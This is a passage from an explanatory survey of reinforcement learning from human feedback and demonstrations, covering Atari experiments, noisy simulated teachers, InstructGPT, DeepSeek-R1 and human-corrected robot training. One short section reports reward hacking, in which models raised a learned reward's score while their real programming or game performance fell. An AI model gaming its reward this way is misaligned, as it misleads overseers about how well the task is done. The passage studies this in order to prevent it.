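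Demonstrations and comparisons also give different kinds of information, which a count of bits doesn't measure. A demonstration mostly shows how to act in the situations the player reached. A comparison can show that the player's way of acting was poor, which more recordings of the same player would not reveal.

### When more labels stop helping

The next table gives the scores Ibarz and colleagues list for agents trained on comparisons alone. The DQN agents are their own, and the A3C agents are from Christiano and colleagues.

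| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

Doubling the number of labels for DQN clearly helped only in Breakout, where scores varied greatly from run to run. In Beamrider and Enduro, the learning algorithm mattered far more than the number of labels. Pong was already solved with fewer labels, so adding more could not help.

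Performance in Seaquest was limited in a different way. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to do this in any set-up. The oracle applied a small penalty when a game ended, but an agent could more than make up for it by staying underwater and shooting more enemies. Bringing divers to the surface earns a large reward, but comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly. The reward model can learn how large this one is only if it happens to be trained on pairs that link it to smaller rewards through intermediate ones.

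Some correct labels are wasted. Enduro awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle then labels one as better instead of calling a tie. The reward model couldn't fit these labels, and its loss stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum. The agent still played well because the model had learned what mattered, such as avoiding crashes.

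With too few labels, errors compound, as *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes. An imprecise reward model distorts the network's estimates of how good each action is, and these already tend to be too high for untried actions. The resulting policy then produces poor clips for the next round of comparisons.

Part of their remedy is to soften the labels. If a label gives the first clip a 100% chance of being preferred, the training loss keeps falling however large the predicted gap between the clips becomes. If the label gives it a 95% chance, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Softening may not help much by itself, since Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from it when they trained a walking robot on 500 answers, a tenth of which were wrong. The other part of the remedy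 is to keep the policy close to actions the agent has tried.

The timing of labels usually makes little difference, as long as they continue throughout training. Lee and colleagues compared asking questions at a constant rate with schedules that began at twice or half that rate. Neither alternative improved results much in most of their tasks. However, all these agents had explored before the first question, so the result may not apply to an agent that starts from random play.

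Old labels also lose value as the agent's behaviour changes. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, nearly half were no longer used. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate labels on a narrow part of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason human labels were less efficient than the oracle's.

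### Teachers who make mistakes

A perfect oracle makes a method look cheaper than it would be with people. Lee and colleagues therefore built a simulated teacher with adjustable faults. It first adds up the true rewards in a clip of H steps, giving later steps more weight:

G = Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t)

It then chooses between two clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each total multiplied by β, the same measure of reliability as in the Boltzmann model. The perfect teacher has γ = 1 and an unlimited β. Each of the other five has one fault or habit:

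- The inconsistent teacher has β = 1, so it sometimes prefers the worse clip, mostly when the two are close.
- The careless teacher reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the choice.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten then carry about 65% of the weight.
- One teacher skips a pair if both clips are poor.
- Another calls a tie if the two totals are close.

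The last two use a threshold that rises as the agent improves. It is a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip. If the agent earns 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points per 50-step clip, and the teacher calls a tie when two clips' totals differ by less than 2.5.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with each teacher on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods worked fairly well with correct answers but often did badly with the careless and inconsistent teachers. Measured in bits, a 10% error rate should remove only about half the information, so roughly twice as many answers should make up for it, but neither method is built to use the answers that efficiently.

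Skipping comparisons and calling ties did no harm, and on the four-legged robot they led to better results than the perfect teacher's answers. This is likely because the perfect teacher has to choose even between clips that hardly differ, and the reward model is then trained on a meaningless difference. This suggests that human annotators should have "tie" and "can't tell" buttons and shouldn't feel pressed to choose.

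Each simulated teacher has only one fault, while a person may be tired, hasty and short-sighted at once. Ibarz and colleagues saw the effect in Pong, where the agent needed very few labels from the oracle but improved considerably when it got more human labels.

### Vision-language models as labellers

The work of labelling would matter much less if a model could do it. Katkuri and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judge images of a simulated robot arm. The arm first explored for 18 attempts, as in PEBBLE. After each of the next 182 attempts, the program drew groups of three, four or five stored images at random, and Luna ranked the images in each group by progress on the task.

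The reward model learns from these rankings through the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the images and then the best of the rest. For three images with predicted rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃,

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃) × e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃)

If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 49%. Three images can be ranked in six orders, so a ranking of three carries up to 2.6 bits of information. A ranking of five carries up to 6.9 bits.

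With four groups per attempt, or 728 rankings by the model in all, the arm opened a drawer in 74% to 86% of test episodes, depending on group size. A baseline with access to the true reward managed 86%. The arm did much worse than the baseline on the other two tasks, closing a door in 40% to 54% of episodes, compared with 100%, and pressing a button in 22% to 41%, compared with 88%. When the model made 728 plain comparisons instead, the arm succeeded in 89% of drawer episodes, 39% of door episodes and 38% of button episodes, so the extra information in a ranking brought no clear benefit.

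Katkuri and colleagues also varied the number of rankings. On the door task, average success was 25% with 182 rankings and 62% with 910, but each average came from only three runs, with standard errors of 20 and 27 points. The first run went from 65% to 75%, the second from 0% to 100%, and the third stayed at 10%. Nearly all of the gain came from the second run, so the result is weak evidence that five times as many rankings help.

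Choosing better images had a more consistent effect. On the drawer task, with only 182 rankings, success rose from 27% to 93% when the program picked images from different stages of the task instead of at random, and all three runs improved. The 27% probably understates how well random choice works, because two further runs raised its average to 49%. Still, in the same three runs, 728 rankings of randomly drawn images averaged 85% success, so a quarter as many rankings did at least as well when the images were well chosen.

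The researchers still had to pick tasks in which progress is visible in a still image, try various camera positions and make the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. For the button task, they told the model to compare how much of the button's shaft was exposed, which comes close to writing a reward in words. The models they tried did poorly on grasping, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy on a simple reaching task. Because the model saw only still images, this set-up couldn't teach anything that depends on movement, such as a graceful backflip. People didn't label the same images, so the experiment doesn't show how many human answers the model's rankings could replace.

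### What theory adds

Theorists study how fast the need for feedback grows as a problem gets harder. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) analyses a method that works in rounds. In each round, the method fits a reward to the preferences collected so far, draws a random reward from those that remain plausible, and trains a policy for it. A person then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

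Like the theorem about BRIDGE, theirs bounds the regret. With high probability, the regret after T comparisons is at most of the order of

√( κ · d³ · T )

times a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of features that make up the reward, and κ measures how one-sided the answers can get.

Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per comparison, which shrinks like √(κd³/T). Under this guarantee, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many answers. If the reward has twice as many features, keeping the average shortfall the same takes about eight times as many.

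The factor κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first clip. If predicted rewards never differ by more than 2, κ is about 9.5. If they can differ by 5, κ is about 150, and the guarantee requires roughly 16 times as many answers. More answers are needed because, as discussed earlier, comparisons between very different clips provide little information.

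These are upper bounds, so a real task may need far fewer answers. Like BRIDGE's bound, this one gives only ratios, not counts. It also assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't cover a network that takes a game's screen as input.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also propose a version that needs fewer answers. It collects a batch of trajectory pairs before updating the reward, so several people can answer at the same time. They compare only the pairs that would give the most information about the features that are still uncertain. In the experiments, this version performed about as well as the original with significantly fewer questions.

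The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. This is often reasonable for a robot with a dense reward. But it assumes away most of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge, because even an agent with exactly the right reward seldom reaches the first key by random play.

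## Agents that start from pre-trained models

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, and much of the human effort went into getting them past senseless behaviour. A language model starts reinforcement learning further along because its developers have already trained it by behavioural cloning on a vast collection of human writing. Each action adds the next token (a word or part of a word) to the text so far.

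A network that picked tokens evenly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Nearly all its answers would be gibberish, so people couldn't usefully compare them. A pre-trained model's first answers are at least coherent. If asked for a packing list, it might ramble or produce more questions of the same kind, as web pages often do, but a person can usually tell which of two such answers is better.

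### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT used the same order as the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues, with demonstrations first and comparisons after. It started from GPT-3, a model that could continue almost any text but often didn't do what users asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.
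2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A reward model trained on the rankings.
3. The model from the first stage practised on 31,000 prompts with PPO, using the reward model's scores. This stage needed no new human labels.

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the second stage produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These provide less information than the same number of separate judgements because pairs from one ranking overlap. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together. They trained the model with the same Bradley-Terry loss used for clips of robots.

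The reward model also started as a copy of a language model that had trained on the demonstrations, with the last layer changed to output a single number, so it could already process the answers it had to score. In the third stage, each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so the arbitrary zero point of the learned reward couldn't encourage the model to prolong an episode. The researchers set the zero point so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

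To stop the model from drifting towards odd text that the reward model overrates, they subtracted a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the current policy, and π_SFT is the policy trained only on demonstrations. If an answer is ten times as likely under π as under π_SFT, the penalty is 2.3β. Video PreTraining used a similar penalty in Minecraft to prevent forgetting.

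The contractors rated GPT-3's answers worst. A carefully written prompt improved the answers, training on demonstrations improved them more, and reinforcement learning produced the best ones. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred them to answers from the largest model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary pre-training text into this stage recovered most of the loss.

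Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons it hadn't trained on, so it was nearly as accurate as another contractor would have been.

All the reinforcement learning models in these tests had trained on demonstrations first, so the results don't show whether that stage was necessary. Most of the ranked answers came from models trained only on demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore influenced what the contractors compared, as in the Atari experiments.

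### Checkable answers and AI judges

For mathematics and programming, a program can now often replace the human judge by checking whether the final answer matches a known one or whether the code passes a set of tests. The reward is once again programmed, and it is sparse. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from such verifiable rewards the standard tool for improving language models' reasoning.

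Other tasks, such as writing, have no answer key, but a second model can compare the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour long ones. Here a model replaces human judges, as it does when vision-language models rank images of a robot arm.

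Replacing the people didn't make the learned reward safer to optimise. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the predicted reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming-contest problems. Similarly, Atari agents' true scores fell when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model.

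### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the missing demonstrations

DeepSeek also tested whether a pre-trained model needs demonstrations at all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

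A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 2 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The advantage plays the same role as G − b in the simple policy-gradient update, with the other answers to the same question providing the baseline.

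At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. If every training question had been that hard, a group of 16 attempts would still have included a correct one 93% of the time. R1-Zero therefore had successes to learn from immediately, unlike a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge. By the end of training, it solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to check its own work and try other approaches, though no one had explicitly taught it to.

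But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of the reasoning. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. The reward did not encourage improvement in any of these areas, since a correct answer in the right format received the full reward however confusing the reasoning was.

For DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the pre-trained model on thousands of worked examples. The original solutions came from R1-Zero, an agent that had already learned the task, and people mainly improved their presentation. The researchers kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.

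*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the examples as a way to avoid instability early in reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues instead describe the motive as mainly a better experience for users. The scores at each stage fit their account better:

| Test | R1-Zero | Worked examples only | Then reinforcement learning on reasoning | After training on 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
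|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General questions, judged by a model (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| American school mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

The model trained only on the worked examples followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then reversed most of that decline in mathematics. The final R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on the American problems and still scored lower on the Chinese ones.

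The examples alone didn't fix the language mixing. In a test on a smaller model that used the same examples, the mixing got worse during reinforcement learning. It stopped getting worse when the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, though this slightly reduced programming performance.

R1-Zero shows that a strong pre-trained model can learn to reason without a separate set of demonstrations. However, its pre-training text already contained demonstrations in the form of a great deal of worked mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this exposure with enabling the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

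### Robots that practise after copying

Failure is a bigger problem for robots than for language models, which can fail a thousand times and use up little more than computing time. A robot that fails may break a part, and someone usually has to put the objects back before it can try again. Robot developers therefore still rely heavily on demonstrations, and they add human corrections while the robot practises.

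*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which only the network that processes camera images is pre-trained, on ordinary photographs. For each task, an operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. These are used to train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

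When the robot starts practising, the operator watches and takes over with a handheld controller if it gets stuck or is about to go wrong. The program keeps the demonstrations and the robot's own experience in separate stores, adds these corrections to both, and draws half of each training batch from each store. Corrections become less frequent as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because they make the learning algorithm overestimate how well the robot's own actions will turn out.

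They tested the system on twelve tasks, including inserting a memory card, assembling parts of a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took six. These times include everything that happened on the robot. Because an operator supervised the training, they are also a rough upper limit on the operator's hours during practice. Imitation learning, in most cases with the same number of practice episodes and a comparable number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%, and the robots it trained took nearly twice as long to complete a task.

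Luo and colleagues also removed the human input from three tasks:

| Task | Cloning, 200 demonstrations | Practice without human input | Practice with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 12% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 35% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With a sparse reward and no human input, the robot never learned any of the tasks. Demonstrations were enough for the flip, a short movement that it could refine by repetition. For the dashboard, practice with demonstrations but no corrections did worse than plain cloning. The robot has to lift the panel with two arms and align several pins at once, so it probably spent its practice time in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. Corrections cover those situations, as DAgger's labels do.

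Physical Intelligence's robots begin with a much more capable policy. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each new task, the researchers fine-tune it on demonstrations of that task and then let it practise. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator can step in to correct mistakes.

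The method, called RECAP, turns these labels into a reward of −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A second network learns to predict the remaining reward, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. If the prediction improves enough after an action, the program marks the action as good. Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a shirt is 100 steps from finishing, and ten steps later it predicts that 70 remain. The robot has done the work of 30 steps in 10, so the advantage is +20. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the predicted number of remaining steps rises to 150, the advantage is −60.

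The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text in its input that gives the mark for each action. Human corrections are always marked good. When the robot works on its own, the line is always set to "good". Failed attempts are still useful because the policy learns what bad actions look like without learning to repeat them when the line is set to "good".

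In the T-shirt and shorts task, the robots practised in two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and after the second the robots completed 50% more items per hour than before practice. For cardboard box assembly, each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator on hand. Output per hour fell at first but doubled after the second round, when the robots folded and labelled the box in time in about 90% of attempts. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

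If every attempt ran to the time limit used in testing, a round of folding would take roughly 17 robot-hours and a round of box assembly roughly 160. An operator would supervise up to 60 of those 160 hours. Actual times were probably lower, since successful attempts finish early. People also had to judge the outcomes and reset the objects.

Amin and colleagues say their robots explore very little, relying on chance variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. They consider this reasonable when the copied policy already behaves sensibly.

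More recent methods mainly change how they collect and use corrections. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately puts the robot in difficulty, for example by making an object slip, and records a person's recovery. This produces more examples of serious trouble than RECAP's practice, because a good policy rarely gets into trouble on its own. *ReF-HIL* (2026) follows HIL-SERL's pattern, with 20 demonstrations and then practice with corrections on five real tasks.

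Pairwise comparisons play little part in these systems. A person can see whether a box is folded, so labelling one attempt as a success or failure is quicker than comparing two. Comparisons, which BRIDGE uses to refine a cloned policy, may be more useful for judging qualities such as neatness or care.

### When every attempt fails

Exploration is still a problem for a pre-trained model on tasks that it almost never solves. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, like the agent in the corridor before its first success. When the model answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, all 16 answers are wrong 85% of the time. When it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this rises to 98%.

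*POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning from hard ones. This can waste a lot of effort. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 prompts, with eight attempts each time a prompt came up, and found that many produced no correct answer for long stretches of training. A weaker model had more such prompts.

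Plain reinforcement learning with GRPO can only reinforce successes that the agent's own random variation produces. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) applied it to a small web-browsing agent on ten selected tasks. On these tasks, the agent sometimes succeeded when it varied its actions at random, but succeeded less often with its usual choices. Training raised its success rate from 20% to 42%, though with only ten tasks, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 40 percentage points. The same training gave no clear improvement on tasks the agent had already mastered.

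For harder tasks, researchers have reused several methods from games. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, the model starts from part of a worked solution and completes the rest, and the length of the given part changes as the model improves. Salimans and Chen did much the same in Montezuma's Revenge by starting their agent near the end of a recorded game. In the twenty-step corridor, a random agent that starts three squares from the end has a one-in-eight chance of finishing without a mistake, compared with one in a million from the beginning. Starting partway also shortens each attempt, so the method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* made about 2.1 passes through the problems with the computing plain GRPO needed for one. Its model kept improving after plain GRPO had levelled off.

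With hints, the model does more of the work itself. *GHPO* (2025) reports a mathematics problem that the model kept failing under ordinary training but solved at least once when given a hint taken from the solution. This is a single case, and a model could learn to depend on hints.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it tests models on the original problems, without hints. In one experiment, the easy problems contained only easy decisions, while each hard problem contained four difficult ones. A model that gets each difficult decision right 5% of the time gets all four right once in 160,000 attempts on average. Plain GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on the easy problems and 0.0% on the hard ones. Adding written reasoning as guidance during training raised accuracy on the hard problems to 99.5%.

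Training accepted an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run. This was enough because the same difficult decisions recurred across problems, so once the model learned to handle one, it could do so in other problems too. The researchers designed the problems that way, and a set of unrelated hard problems might need many more guided answers.

Easier tasks can help even without a worked solution. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on puzzles about finding a path through a network of points. A model trained only on networks with five branches and paths of five steps solved about 65% of the hard puzzles, which had ten of each. Training on an equal mixture of easy and hard puzzles raised this to about 85%. A denser reward is not always enough to get training started. A method that rewarded each step by how much it helped a second model reach the answer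 failed on the hard puzzles, even when the second model could solve most of the puzzles.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) makes a problem easier by changing its format, for example to multiple choice. It used problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row, on which plain GRPO achieved little or nothing. The model was more accurate in the easier formats, and after training on correct answers in those formats, it also did better on the original open-ended versions. The model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row about half the time. Multiple choice also rewards lucky guesses. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of 16 guesses almost always contains a rewarded answer, but the reasoning behind that answer may be wrong.

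The remedies also differ in what people have to supply. Partial solutions and hints taken from solutions require someone, or a stronger model, to have solved the problem already. Multiple choice requires only the correct answer and some plausible wrong ones. A program can generate easier versions of the path puzzles, but few real tasks have a difficulty setting that can be adjusted.
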